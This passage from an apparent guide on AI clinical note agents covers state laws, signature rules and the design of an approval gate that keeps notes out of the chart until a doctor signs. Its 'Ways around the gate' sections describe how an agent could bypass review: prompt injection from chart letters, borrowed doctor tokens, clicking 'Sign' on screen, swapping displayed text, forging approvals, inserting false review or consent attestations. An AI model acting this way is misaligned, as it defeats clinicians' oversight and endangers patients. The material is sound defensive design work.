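The civil penalties go up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one, and $250,000 if the violator knowingly used protected health information for financial gain.

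The enacted law is better read as not covering a plain scribe, one that only writes up what people said. The law permits practitioners to use AI "for diagnostic purposes" if they meet a list of conditions. A practitioner who uses the software only to write up the visit doesn't need that permission and so doesn't have to meet the conditions. The legislature also removed "or other purposes", the words that would most clearly have covered scribes. The best argument for the broader reading is the phrase "all records created with artificial intelligence", which certainly describes an AI-drafted note, but that phrase appears in the list of conditions for diagnostic use.

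Few products are that simple, though. In the back-pain example from the *New England Journal of Medicine* essay, the draft recommended physical therapy. If the software generated that recommendation, rather than recording what the doctor said during the visit, it recommended a course of treatment, and the Texas conditions plausibly apply. The draft looks the same either way, so the doctor may not know which happened. A Texas practice would be wise to treat any scribe that can write an assessment and plan as diagnostic, and therefore to review its notes and tell patients about it.

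The enacted law doesn't mention a signature or a deadline, even for diagnostic AI. It leaves how the review is done to the medical board's standards. Unless those standards require otherwise, a doctor could file a note at noon and review it that evening, which the original bill would have forbidden.

### Other states

Illinois has gone further for therapy professionals. Its 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows licensed professionals to use AI to prepare therapy notes if they keep full responsibility for the output. They must review and approve any treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations that AI generates. If the software records or transcribes the session, they must first notify the client in writing and obtain consent. The approval requirement does not cover the whole note, and it does not apply to family doctors.

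California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to providers that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI produced it, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. The law does not require that review. It also may not cover visit notes, because clinicians write them mainly for the chart, even if patients can later read them on the portal.

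A company that sells one note agent nationwide therefore can't cite a uniform state requirement that clinicians approve notes. Its customers' simplest course is to adopt the abandoned Texas wording as their own policy, because it is short, covers every kind of AI output, and requires review before filing.

### Signatures that may not count

Where a rule does require a signature, a name and a time stamp may not satisfy it. Bulk signing, in which a doctor signs, say, thirty drafts with one click, may fall short because under A-0450 the author is supposed to verify the accuracy of "the entry being authenticated". CMS does accept a single signature for many items in some circumstances. For example, a practitioner can sign the last page of a preprinted order set without initialling every ticked box, but that order set is one document for one patient.

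A single click at six o'clock can reasonably complete all thirty notes if the doctor opened and corrected each draft during the day. If the doctor never opened them, the click verified nothing, and the hospital has a weak case that its method meets the guideline. The ban on auto-authentication doesn't quite settle the matter, because CMS describes auto-authentication as signing an entry that the practitioner cannot review, and the doctor could have read these drafts. In a private practice, the same click might well satisfy a Medicare reviewer, who sees only a signed and dated note, but CMS warns that anyone who uses an electronic signature accepts responsibility for the authenticity of the information.

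*Signing by staff* is easier to judge. The guideline forbids delegating authentication codes "to another individual", so a hospital doctor who gives an assistant a password to clear the queue breaks it. The hospital's policies must also ensure that only the person whose signature a code represents uses it. This stops the note agent from using the doctor's code, even though the ban on delegation might not cover software, which is not an individual.

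Staff can still do much of the work before the clinician signs. Medicare allows a physician to rely on a medical student's note of a visit without rewriting it, as long as the physician reviews, signs and dates it. The same arrangement would suit a nurse or assistant who tidies up an AI draft. Under HHS's rule on claims attachments, an authorised clerk can sign the package that goes to the insurer but not the doctor's note inside it.

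Co-signing causes trouble when the first signer didn't check the draft. Suppose a resident, a doctor still in training, hears about the penicillin reaction but signs the note without reading it, and a supervising physician then countersigns. Under A-0450, state law and hospital policy determine whether a countersignature is necessary. The supervisor's signature may well satisfy the regulation, under which either the person who provided the service or the person responsible for evaluating it can sign. But a supervisor who wasn't in the room when the patient mentioned hives can't tell that the draft is wrong. The hospital would do better to require the resident's review first and treat the countersignature as an addition to it.

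A doctor may also go on leave with drafts still unsigned. For orders, the regulation lets another practitioner responsible for the patient sign instead, if state law and hospital policy permit. The paragraph on entries in general does not include this permission. A colleague who took over the patient's care could write and sign a new note, but signing the absent doctor's draft would mean vouching for an account of a conversation the colleague never heard.

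Doctors who dictated letters sometimes marked them "dictated but not read". A doctor who uses that phrase admits to not having verified the text, which A-0450 requires the author to do. Medicare reviewers do not accept "signed but not read" either. The equivalent for AI-drafted notes is a footer such as "This note was generated by AI and may contain errors". A footer that explains how the note was produced does no harm and may help a later reader, but it contradicts the signature if it indicates that nobody has checked the text.

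### Statements the software writes for the signer

Notes often include an *attestation*, a statement of fact that binds the signer, such as "I reviewed this note" or "the patient agreed to the recording." In older guidance on human scribes, CGS Medicare (2012) advised physicians to add their own line after the scribe's entry, confirming that the note accurately reflected their work. A line written by the physician is some evidence of review, but a note agent can insert the same line in every draft before anyone has reviewed it.

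A lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, alleges that Sharp secretly recorded visits and falsely documented that patients had consented, according to de Marco (2025) in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. Sharp began using an AI scribe from Abridge in April 2025, according to the complaint. HealthExec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* reports that Sharp is accused of marking patients as having agreed instead of asking them. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a conversation.

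The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, learned of the recording by reading the visit notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Saucedo filed the proposed class action in San Diego Superior Court in late November 2025. It seeks damages, a correction to Saucedo's medical records and proper consent in future. Sharp told ArcaMax that it could not comment on pending litigation. As of early December 2026, no ruling or settlement appears to be public, and the claims remain allegations. TechTarget reports that patients filed a similar suit in federal court on April 8, 2026 against two other California providers, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, alleging that Abridge's scribe made recordings without consent.

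If the allegation about Sharp's notes is true, the clinicians who signed them vouched for conversations that never took place, regardless of whether a person or software wrote the words. That doesn't settle who should pay for the error. A false consent statement, like a false allergy entry, does more damage than a missing one. If the software puts the statement in every note, the statement is no longer useful evidence, even for patients who did consent.

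Medicare's signature attestation is a better model because the note's author has to create it. A note agent could similarly leave consent blank until someone has asked the patient and entered the answer, ideally before the recording starts. It could also leave "I reviewed this note" out of the draft, so that the words appear only when the clinician confirms them when signing.

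## How to build a gate the software cannot pass alone

An approval gate is a technical restriction that prevents a clinic's note agent from filing a note without the doctor's approval. An instruction telling the agent not to do so is not a gate, because the agent could still file the note. A clinic can test for a gate by sending a filing request from the agent's account without an approval and checking whether the note appears in the chart.

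A language model processes an instruction to wait for approval together with the rest of its input, including the transcript and old notes. It usually complies, but it can misjudge whether approval has been given. A doctor who ends a visit with "great, that all looks fine" may be talking about a rash, and the model may treat this as approval of the note. The model may also act on a sentence in a chart letter, such as "please file this summary". (Planting such a sentence on purpose is called prompt injection.) A rule in ordinary software outside the model blocks the filing request in both cases. The instruction is still worth including because it reduces the number of requests the gate has to block.

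Agents that draft notes are also gaining more ways to act. In *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*, Pennic (2026) describes how a scribe vendor moved from writing up visits to carrying out tasks. Epic, the largest US EHR vendor, lets hospitals build their own agents. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) reports that autonomous agents at Advocate Health already prepare charts for the inpatient pharmacy and for infusions. Epic plans to add connections for incoming and outgoing agents in 2027 (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). Which tasks outside software may perform, and who controls its access, are still in dispute.

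### The states of a note

A gate needs a state machine, which is a list of the states a note can be in and a rule for each change of state.

| Change of state | Who or what may cause it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New → drafted | Note agent or staff | The draft names one patient and one encounter (the EHR's term for a visit) |
| Drafted → under review | Responsible clinician | Opens the draft |
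| Under review → signed | Responsible clinician | Passes a fresh identity check for this exact text |
| Signed → filed | Gate software | Text, patient and encounter match what the clinician signed |
| Signed → under review | Gate software | The text has changed, or the approval has expired |
| Drafted or under review → rejected | Responsible clinician | Discards the draft |
| Filed → amended | Responsible clinician | Signs the addendum or corrected version |

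The agent appears only in the first row. It may revise a draft, but each revision creates a new version that the clinician has to review. While the clinician has a draft open, the agent's revisions should go into a separate copy so that the text doesn't change while they read it. The agent can't revive a rejected draft, but it may start a new one.

No row allows a note to be signed just because time has passed, but a timer can remind the doctor about a waiting draft or alert a supervisor.

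Many EHRs combine signing and filing in one click. The table separates them because the doctor may sign in the scribe vendor's app, which then has to send the note to the EHR. The connection can fail, or another program can change the text before it arrives.

### What the gate checks

The gate depends on separate permissions. The note agent's account can create and revise drafts but can't sign or file them. Clinicians sign through their own accounts. The gate writes finished notes to the EHR through a third account, which no person or agent uses to log in. Anyone who controlled that account could file anything, so its credentials have to be stored where the agent can't reach them. If a vendor runs the agent and the gate with the same credentials, the agent could file notes without a clinician's signature.

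The gate checks the clinician's identity again at signing, even if they logged in an hour ago, because an open session shows only that the clinician was at the computer earlier. The check should require something that software on the computer can't supply, such as a fingerprint or a touch on a hardware key. A saved password is too weak because an agent operating the computer could fill it in. Drug Enforcement Administration rules already require a similar step, two-factor authentication, when doctors sign electronic prescriptions for controlled substances such as opioids. If the check takes three seconds, a doctor who signs thirty notes a day would spend a minute and a half on it.

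The gate then ties the approval to the exact text with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string. Changing a single character produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string. The gate calculates the hash from the text and the patient and encounter identifiers, then stores it with the clinician's name and the time.

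Many notes contain the same words, so without the identifiers, an approval for "Blood pressure well controlled, return in six months" would also fit that sentence in another patient's chart. Epic tells developers that an app opened from a patient's chart should stay on that patient for the whole session. The hash adds a check when the note is filed.

Anyone who has the text can calculate its hash, so the agent could forge an approval if it could write to the gate's list of approvals. The gate should keep that list where the agent has no write access, or sign each approval with a cryptographic key that only the gate holds.

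Editing a note after it is signed automatically voids the approval, because the new text has a different hash. A time limit on approval is also sensible. If a signed note hasn't reached the EHR by the next morning, something has probably broken, and new test results may have made the text out of date.

Finally, the gate *blocks drafts by default*. If the identity service is down or the approval is missing, the draft stays out of the record. During an outage, the doctor can write and sign a short note directly in the EHR, or on paper if the EHR is down as well. This way the ward still has notes, and the hospital doesn't have to let the agent file drafts before anyone has approved them.

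The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode. Here, `changes` means anything else the agent proposes to alter in the chart, such as the allergy list.

```
sign(draft, clinician):
    v = fixed copy of the draft
    require clinician is responsible for v.encounter
    show v.text and v.changes on the gate's own screen
    h = SHA256(v.text, v.patient, v.encounter, v.changes)
    require fresh_identity_check(clinician, h)
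    save approval(draft.id, h, clinician, time)

file(draft):
    v = fixed copy of the draft
    h = SHA256(v.text, v.patient, v.encounter, v.changes)
    a = latest approval for draft.id
    require a exists and a.h == h and a has not expired
    write v to the EHR as a finished note
    read the stored note back; if it differs, alert the clinician

if any "require" fails or gets no answer: stop and do not file
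```

Any program may call `file`, including the agent, because the call does nothing without a matching approval.

In the penicillin case, the agent writes version 1 with "no known drug allergies" and calls `file`. The gate finds no approval and rejects the call. The doctor opens the draft, remembers the hives, changes the line to "penicillin: hives" and signs version 2. Before the gate files it, the agent finishes a second pass over the transcript and restores the false line, which creates version 3. Its hash doesn't match the one in the approval, so the gate sends the note back for review. The doctor corrects the line again and signs version 4, and the gate files it.

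If the doctor had signed version 1 without reading it, every check would have passed and the false line would now be in the chart. The gate can verify that this doctor approved this text for this patient, but not that the doctor read it.

### How FHIR records an approval

HL7's FHIR standard usually represents a note as a *DocumentReference*, which describes the document and either contains it or links to it. The mandatory `status` field shows whether the reference is current, superseded or entered in error. The optional `docStatus` field shows whether the document itself is preliminary, final, amended or entered in error. An unsigned draft can therefore have a `status` of "current", and a program that treats "current" as "signed" will present the draft as finished.

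HL7 defines a preliminary document as one that may be incomplete or unverified, and a final document as one that is complete and "verified by an appropriate person". If an agent marks a note "final" before anyone has read it, the status falsely indicates that a person verified the note, and the field has no built-in check for this.

Other fields record who vouched for the text. In FHIR R4, the version most US systems use, a DocumentReference can name one `authenticator`. Composition, FHIR's format for a document with structured sections, has an `attester` field that records who attested to the document, when, and in what capacity, such as professional or legal. R5, the next version, adds an `attester` field to DocumentReference. A separate Provenance record can describe how someone or something produced a particular version of the note and can carry a digital signature.

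| State in the gate | `docStatus` | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted or under review | preliminary | Provenance naming the note agent |
| Signed but not filed | preliminary | The approval, kept by the gate |
| Filed | final | The clinician as authenticator or attester; Provenance with a signature |
| Amended | amended | The clinician who signed the change, and the time |
| Rejected | No exact equivalent | "Entered in error", if the EHR had stored the draft |

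FHIR's four codes don't distinguish an unopened draft from a signed note on its way to the EHR, so the gate has to track those states itself.

The digital signature in the Provenance record is better evidence of a clinician's approval than the `authenticator` and `attester` fields, which contain a name that some program filled in. The signature also reveals any later change to the text, but it is evidence of approval only if the agent can't use the signing key. The Provenance record should point to a specific version of the note, because a link to the note in general may lead to text the clinician never saw.

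### Whether a SMART scope can forbid a final note

*SMART on FHIR* is the standard way for an app to get permission to use an EHR's FHIR interface. The permission takes the form of *scopes*, such as this one:

`system/DocumentReference.c?category=clinical-note`

The access scope allows software acting on its own (`system`) to create (`c`) documents in the clinical-note category. Replacing `system` with `user` would have the software act for a logged-in clinician, and replacing `c` with `u` would allow updates instead of new documents.

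Ideally, a note agent's scope would end in `doc-status=preliminary` to cover only drafts. But the part after the question mark uses FHIR's standard search parameters, and R4 has none for `docStatus`. HL7 (2020) included one in a draft of R5, and HL7 (2025) has kept it in the ballot version of R6. An R4 server could define its own parameter, but a developer couldn't expect other hospitals' servers to recognise it. *Writing Clinical Notes*, a page in HL7's US Core guide to using FHIR in the United States, recommends scopes that filter only by category.

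In practice, the EHR server has to reject final notes from the agent even with the ideal scope, because a scope has no effect until the server checks incoming notes against it. Since `docStatus` is optional, a server that rejects only "final" would accept a note with no `docStatus`. It would also accept "amended", which implies that someone had already finalised the note. If the agent can update notes, the server also has to check the result of each update. Otherwise the agent could create a permitted draft and then change its status to final.

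A scope also controls only which accounts may write finished notes. It can't require that a clinician has approved this particular text. At least one account must have that permission, and the hash check is essential for that account.

These scopes have had little practical testing. A working draft of the HL7 page, also called *Writing Clinical Notes*, includes discussion from a connectathon, where developers test their systems against each other. Most of the servers used were open, and only one had SMART authorisation.

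### What EHR vendors let outside software write

The United States has no common standard for sending an AI draft to an EHR. The HL7 page covers "direct write", in which a provider's app files a note immediately, but excludes draft workflows such as ambient scribing. Its guidance is informative and carries no certification requirements.

The same page offers a better model for notes that patients send in. A server may return "202 Accepted" and hold the note until someone reviews it. An EHR vendor could treat AI drafts the same way.

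Some interfaces accept only finished notes. Oracle's *Create a document reference* describes the FHIR interface of the EHR formerly called Cerner. An app acting for a logged-in provider can create a note only with the status "final" and with that provider as the author, so it can't leave a draft for the provider to check. An app with system access can use "final" or "amended", and it can also name the practitioner who authenticated the document. That practitioner must have a valid ID in Oracle's system, but the documentation doesn't describe any proof that the person approved the text.

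This is a problem for hospitals that want a review step. In January 2026, a developer working for Gillette Children's Specialty Healthcare asked on Oracle's forum how to create preliminary documents for providers to sign in PowerChart, Oracle's software for clinicians. *DocumentReference Preliminary Status* (Brown, 2026) shows no replies. Meditab's Composition interface also requires documents to have the status "final". With interfaces like these, the gate has to keep the draft outside the EHR until the clinician signs it.

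Other vendors let the caller choose a note's status. Halaxy's *Create DocumentReference* requires the caller to mark a note as either preliminary (draft) or final (published). Hint's *Create Clinical Note Interaction* lists "draft" and "signed" among the status values. Unless the vendor has further checks, an agent with direct access to either interface could mark its own note final or signed. A clinic can prevent this by routing the agent's requests through a small program that forwards only drafts to the EHR.

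Elation Health's design suits an approval gate better because the agent can't declare a note signed when creating it. The request described in Elation's *Create Note* has no field for a signature or a finished status. The EHR's response includes an `is_draft` field and a list of signatures, each with a user, a time and a role. One possible role is "staff_autofiler", and a clinic should ask Elation what can trigger it.

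Epic's *By Interface Type* lists FHIR functions to create, read and search for clinical notes, but none to update them. An agent limited to these functions could add notes but couldn't rewrite a signed one. The list doesn't show whether a newly created note is a draft or is already filed, so a hospital should test this in a non-production copy of its EHR before it grants access.

Software can use such interfaces without a person operating it. Awell Health, which sells software for automating care workflows, describes an extension that reads from and writes to Epic, server to server, without direct involvement by patients or practitioners. That kind of connection has a review step only if the hospital or the vendor has built one.

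### Labels for AI-written text

HL7 is also drafting a standard label for AI content. The draft, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, requires any FHIR resource that AI has influenced to carry the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence Asserted") in its security metadata. Other software can find the label there without any logic specific to the resource type. A system can also label a single element, such as one AI-written comment in a report that people otherwise wrote.

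The label shows that AI was involved but not how. The guide uses a Provenance record for those details, which according to HL7 captures the model, its input and its output. The record can also cover human review, but the guide doesn't require one for every labelled resource. *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025), a post on a health IT standards blog, suggests treating the label as a cue to search for a Provenance record.

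In the penicillin case, the label would show the next clinician that software helped write the note, but not whether the doctor had checked the allergy line. The label should stay after signing, because the software still influenced the text. If nearly every note has the label, though, clinicians will probably stop noticing it. It may be more useful to other programs, such as a chart summariser that could leave out labelled text with no signature.

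Elation Health marks individual passages as written by AI or taken from a template, and has a field for the part of the transcript that an AI passage is based on. If that text appeared beside the note's allergy line, a doctor could compare the two in seconds, although the comparison wouldn't expose an error in the transcript itself.

A server could also refuse to file any AIAST-labelled note as final without an approval. This rule would miss any note the agent sent without the label, so the server should add the label to everything that arrives from the agent's account. The US Core page already lets servers add the label for notes from patients when the sender has omitted it.

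### Ways around the gate

*The agent acts as the doctor.* This can happen without an attack. When a doctor opens an AI scribe from within the EHR, the scribe may receive an access token with the doctor's permissions. On Oracle's interface, its notes would then be final and list the doctor as author.

A note agent is safer connecting to Epic through a background account that can only create drafts than through the doctor's token, which carries far more authority than drafting requires. This is true only if the hospital keeps the account that narrow, which is easier because Epic grants access one function at a time. Epic recommends using the end user's token whenever possible. When an app connects as a backend system instead, Epic runs its security checks on the background account, not on the person using the app. The recommendation makes sense for an app that displays charts, because it stops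 a receptionist from seeing more through the app than in Epic itself.

An agent can also operate the screen. Epic has desktop interfaces through which outside programs can log in and open activities, and a general-purpose agent that controls the mouse could click "Sign". The EHR would receive that click from the right account on the right computer. The fresh identity check would then be the main obstacle, so it should require a physical act. Epic has an interface for external authentication devices, so a hospital may be able to connect a fingerprint reader.

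Even then, software that controls the screen could display one note and submit another for signature. The gate should therefore display the note on a device or in a window that the agent can't alter, and tie the identity check to the hash of the displayed text.

*Someone changes the note after approval.* The hash detects changes made before the gate files the note, but another program may alter the EHR's copy just as the gate updates it. Oracle returns a version tag whenever a program creates or updates a document, and the next update should include that tag. If another program has changed the document since, the tags won't match and the server can refuse the update.

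Harmless formatting changes can cause false alarms. Hint warns that its interface may lose some rich-text formatting when a program reads a note and sends it back, which would change the hash even if the words stayed the same. A gate can avoid this by converting the text to a fixed plain format before hashing it. The conversion must keep everything with clinical meaning, including line breaks in a medication list and any crossed-out text.

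An agent with update permission could also hide a signed note without changing its text. According to the HL7 page, an app can mark a note "entered in error" by sending little more than the note's ID, the new status and the patient. The server may then leave the note out of search results. If the doctor's corrected note disappeared this way, a colleague might find only an older one with "no known drug allergies". Retracting a note should therefore require a clinician's signature, as amending one does.

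If the gate is slow, a doctor may copy the draft from the scribe's window into a blank note and sign it in the EHR. The note still has a clinician's signature, but it loses the AI label, the Provenance record and the link to the draft, so it looks as if the doctor typed it. Blocking the copy command helps little, because a determined user can retype the text. The clinic should make the approved route quicker than copying. It can also compare signed notes with recent drafts to find text that bypassed the gate.

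Text can also reach the chart through HL7v2, a message format older than FHIR. Epic has a web service that accepts HL7v2 messages and can pass them to an interface inside the EHR, so a hospital that protects only its FHIR interface may leave this route open. The hospital's inventory should cover every account the vendor holds, including any left over from an earlier dictation system.

*The agent changes something besides the note.* Epic has separate functions for adding allergies and problems, so an agent that can't file a note may still be able to change the problem list. According to Canvas Medical's *Beta* documentation for its Note API, creating a billable note also creates a claim. If an agent creates the note as a draft, the clinic needs to make sure the claim doesn't reach the insurer before the doctor signs. Healthcare Dive reports that Epic's own scribe can suggest orders based on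 the conversation. This is safe only if no order is placed until a clinician acts on the suggestion.

Signing the note shouldn't automatically approve these changes. The signing screen should list each one separately, for example "Add to allergy list: penicillin, hives", and let the doctor decline it while accepting the note. The gate then calculates the hash from both the note's text and the accepted changes, so the approval no longer matches if the agent later adds a diagnosis code.

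The EHR may still carry out only part of what the doctor approved. FHIR can bundle several changes so that all of them succeed or none do, but the US Core page doesn't require servers to support this for notes. The gate may therefore have to send the note and the allergy update separately. If the update fails, the allergy list will be wrong even though the note is correct. To reduce this risk, the gate can update the allergy list first, file the note only after the EHR confirms the change, and alert the doctor if either step fails.

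## What patient data the agent may reach

The doctor's approval controls what a note agent files, but it can't undo what the agent has already read. In the penicillin case, the agent needs the chart's allergy list to draft the allergy line well. It has little use for a ten-year-old note about the patient's divorce and no use for another patient's chart. If a detail from either ends up in the draft, or in a copy on a vendor's server, privacy has been harmed before the doctor opens the note.

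The Security Rule requires controls on who and what can access the system that holds the chart. The Privacy Rule limits how much of the chart may be used for each purpose. A clinic has to apply both when it decides what its agent may read.

### Access duties in the Security Rule

The access-control standard, 45 CFR 164.312(a), requires systems that maintain ePHI to allow access only to people and "software programs that have been granted access rights" (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*). The rule defines access as the ability or means to read, write, modify or communicate data, so a clinic that connects an agent to all its charts has given it access to all of them, even if the agent reads one chart per visit.

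| Provision | Duty | Status | For a note agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164.312(a)(2)(i) | Give each user a unique name or number for identifying and tracking them | Required | The agent needs its own identifier |
| 164.312(a)(2)(ii) | Have a procedure for obtaining necessary ePHI in an emergency | Required | Clinicians need a way into the chart that doesn't depend on the agent |
| 164.312(a)(2)(iii) | End a session after a set period of inactivity | Addressable | The agent's access should expire |
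| 164.312(a)(2)(iv) | Have a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt ePHI | Addressable | Covers stored drafts, transcripts and chart extracts |
| 164.312(d) | Verify that a person or entity seeking access is who or what it claims to be | Standard with no separate specifications | The agent needs its own credential |
| 164.308(a)(3) | Give staff appropriate access and keep others out | Standard; all three specifications addressable | Determines which staff may run the agent |
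| 164.308(a)(4) | Authorise access in line with the Privacy Rule | Standard; its specifications for clinics are addressable | Calls for a policy on what the agent may read |

HHS last amended section 164.312 in 2013, according to eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, and some of the wording doesn't clearly fit AI agents. A "user" is a person or entity with authorised access, but the definition of authentication mentions only a person. It is safer to treat the agent as a user, because the access standard names software programs and the identity-check standard covers entities.

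Automatic logoff ends a session after a period of inactivity, which suits a nurse who walks away from a computer. An agent that checks for new test results every minute is never inactive, so its session might never end. A fixed expiry time would serve the same purpose, and a clinic could document it as its equivalent alternative. The current rule doesn't specify an encryption method. The pending amendments would require encryption consistent with "prevailing cryptographic standards", but the EHR Association criticises this wording because it doesn't specify a standard either.

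Section 164.308(a)(4) matters most for the agent's read access because it connects the Security Rule to the Privacy Rule. Even a permission that works as a technical control is too broad if the Privacy Rule wouldn't allow that much data for the agent's purpose.

### Whether a summariser may read the whole chart

The Privacy Rule's *minimum necessary* standard, 45 CFR 164.502(b), requires reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose needs. It has an exception for "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment", which covers PHI that moves between organisations. A summariser mostly reads charts inside one organisation, so the standard still applies to most of its work. HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery* confirms that internal uses for treatment "are not exempt".

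HIPAA's minimum necessary standard can apply to some of the data used in a summary and not to the rest. Suppose a hospital's summariser writes a digest for a cardiologist. If the patient's family doctor sends records to the hospital for treatment, the treatment exception applies and the doctor can send everything. The standard does apply when the summariser reads the hospital's own chart, because that is an internal use. If the hospital also sends extracts to a vendor's language model, it discloses PHI to a company that isn't a health care provider. The exception's plain wording doesn't cover that disclosure, so the hospital should assume that the standard applies, although the vendor might argue that it is acting for a provider. The standard also applies if the same software rereads the chart to suggest billing codes, because payment is not treatment.

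HIPAA's minimum necessary limit is loose for internal use. Section 164.514(d), in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, requires a covered entity to identify which classes of staff need PHI, which categories of PHI they need, and any appropriate conditions on their access. Nobody may use an entire medical record unless it is "specifically justified" as the amount reasonably necessary. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that a hospital can meet this condition without reviewing each use if its policies explicitly state that the entire record is necessary and include a justification.

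A hospital may let a summariser read the whole chart if its policy allows this and explains why. A policy that gives "doctors and nurses" full access may not cover the summariser, because the regulation's classes consist of people in the workforce, not programs. A doctor's own access arguably extends to a tool that works only for that doctor, but adding a line about the tool to the policy would remove the doubt.

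HHS has not clearly defined an adequate justification. Its advisory committee on health data, NCVHS (2016), recommended that HHS clarify what one contains and give specific examples. The HHS guidance page, last reviewed in 2013, gives the example of doctors and nurses involved in treatment but no test for whether a justification is adequate.

A policy that justifies access for each task is easier to defend than one for "AI tools" in general, because some tasks need more of the record than others. There is a good case for giving a summariser full access before a hospital admission, when the only mention of hives may be in a discharge letter from 2009. The case is weaker for a scribe that writes up a visit for a sore throat, since the allergy list, current medications, active problems and last few notes would usually be enough.

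A clinic writing that policy now should check it against the Privacy Rule amendments that take effect in January 2027. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reports that HHS adopted them partly to support care coordination. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists disclosures to social services among the changes. An agent that prepares summaries for a housing charity, for example, would need a separate analysis under the amended text.

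### How the agent identifies itself

A *shared service account* is a single login that software uses for every doctor and patient. If only the note agent uses it, the account identifies the agent and arguably satisfies the unique-identification rule, but it doesn't identify the clinician the agent is working for. If the billing software or the vendor's engineers also use the account, the clinic can't tell which of them used it, and the account fails the rule.

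The account also needs access to the records of every patient any of the doctors might see, so the agent's own software would have to stop a receptionist from getting a summary of a chart that the EHR wouldn't let them open.

With a *borrowed login*, the agent uses Dr. Lee's password or open session. The username is unique, but Dr. Lee and the agent share it, so the clinic can't tell which of them read a chart. This fails unique identification on any sensible reading. It also conflicts with 164.312(d), because the entity seeking access is not who it claims to be.

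A *delegated token* is a temporary credential that names both the clinician and the agent. SMART on FHIR relies on OAuth 2.0, a general standard for granting software limited access, and an OAuth extension called token exchange has a separate field for a party that acts on someone else's behalf. In simplified form, a token for one visit might contain this:

```
subject:   dr-lee
actor:     note-agent-2
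patient:   4471
may read:  allergies, medications, problems, last three notes
expires:   15 minutes after issue
```

The token satisfies unique identification if each identifier belongs to one user and the EHR records both identifiers. If the EHR records only the subject, Dr. Lee will appear to have read everything personally, which is the same problem that borrowed logins cause.

A delegated token should grant only the permissions that the clinician and the agent share. Dr. Lee may read the whole chart and sign notes, but the agent may read only four categories of data and can never sign, so the token covers only reading those four categories. A clinic can use delegated tokens for reading and keep a separate account with limited permissions for creating drafts.

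Some agents prepare charts overnight, when no doctor is logged in. The clinic's scheduling system could then request a token for each of the next day's patients, naming the doctor on the appointment. If a doctor leaves the clinic, closing their account should also stop the server from issuing tokens in their name, whereas a shared service account would keep working.

Narrow permissions also limit the damage from prompt injection. If a letter in the chart contains instructions to fetch other patients' records, the agent may follow them, but the server will reject the request because the token covers only patient 4471.

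### NIST's work on identity for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards and security guidance, began work on this problem in 2026. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper consists largely of questions, several of which apply directly to an agent that drafts clinical notes. NIST asks how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions, and how to limit permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need.

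Booth and colleagues also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it. A prescription, a clinic address and a run of missed appointments may each be unremarkable, but a summary that lists them together could reveal an addiction.

The project may not cover every note agent, because it excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to a language model's input. Many chart summarisers do little else. An agent that writes to the EHR fits the scope better. None of the project's three suggested use cases concerns health care.

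The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors. NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). NIST has not yet published its planned practical guide.

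In NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. They call credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and single out the sharing of health information as an area where people must be able to prove who did what. They also warn against long-lived tokens. Anyone who obtains a copy of an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, and developers often leave copies in configuration files and logs. A newer technique called DPoP makes the sender prove possession of a matching cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

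This supports choosing the delegated token, though it doesn't change what HIPAA requires. A clinic can also use it to ask a vendor specific questions, such as how long the vendor's tokens last and whether they work from another computer.

Fisher and Galluzzo also caution against asking a person to approve each new data source an agent requests. People who see too many such prompts start clicking "allow" by reflex. A doctor with thirty patients shouldn't have to give approval every time the agent reads a medication list, so software has to make most of these decisions under rules the clinic sets in advance.

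### Roles and attributes

*Role-based access control* gives each role a fixed set of permissions, such as letting every cardiologist read every cardiac record. *Attribute-based access control* checks facts about the requester, the data, the action and the circumstances for each request. Under such a rule, Dr. Lee might be allowed to read a patient's record because that patient has an appointment with Dr. Lee today.

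HIPAA requires neither role-based nor attribute-based access control. HHS originally proposed that the Security Rule require context-based, role-based or user-based access, according to the official commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*. The final rule instead requires unique identification and an emergency procedure. The Privacy Rule's wording fits both methods, since "classes of persons" resemble roles and "conditions appropriate to such access" resemble attributes. HHS expressly allows role-based policies that give treating staff the whole record.

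Roles are easier to check than attributes because a privacy officer can read a list of twenty roles in an afternoon and spot one that is too broad. But a "note agent" role would have to cover every patient the agent might write about, while attributes can limit access to the current patient, task and hour.

Attribute-based rules depend on accurate data. If a colleague takes over Dr. Lee's patients at short notice and nobody updates the schedule, the server will refuse the agent's requests. This could cause the same error as in the penicillin case, because an agent that can't open the allergy list may write "no known drug allergies". When the server refuses access to the list, the agent's software should insert "allergy list not available" into the draft without relying on the language model.

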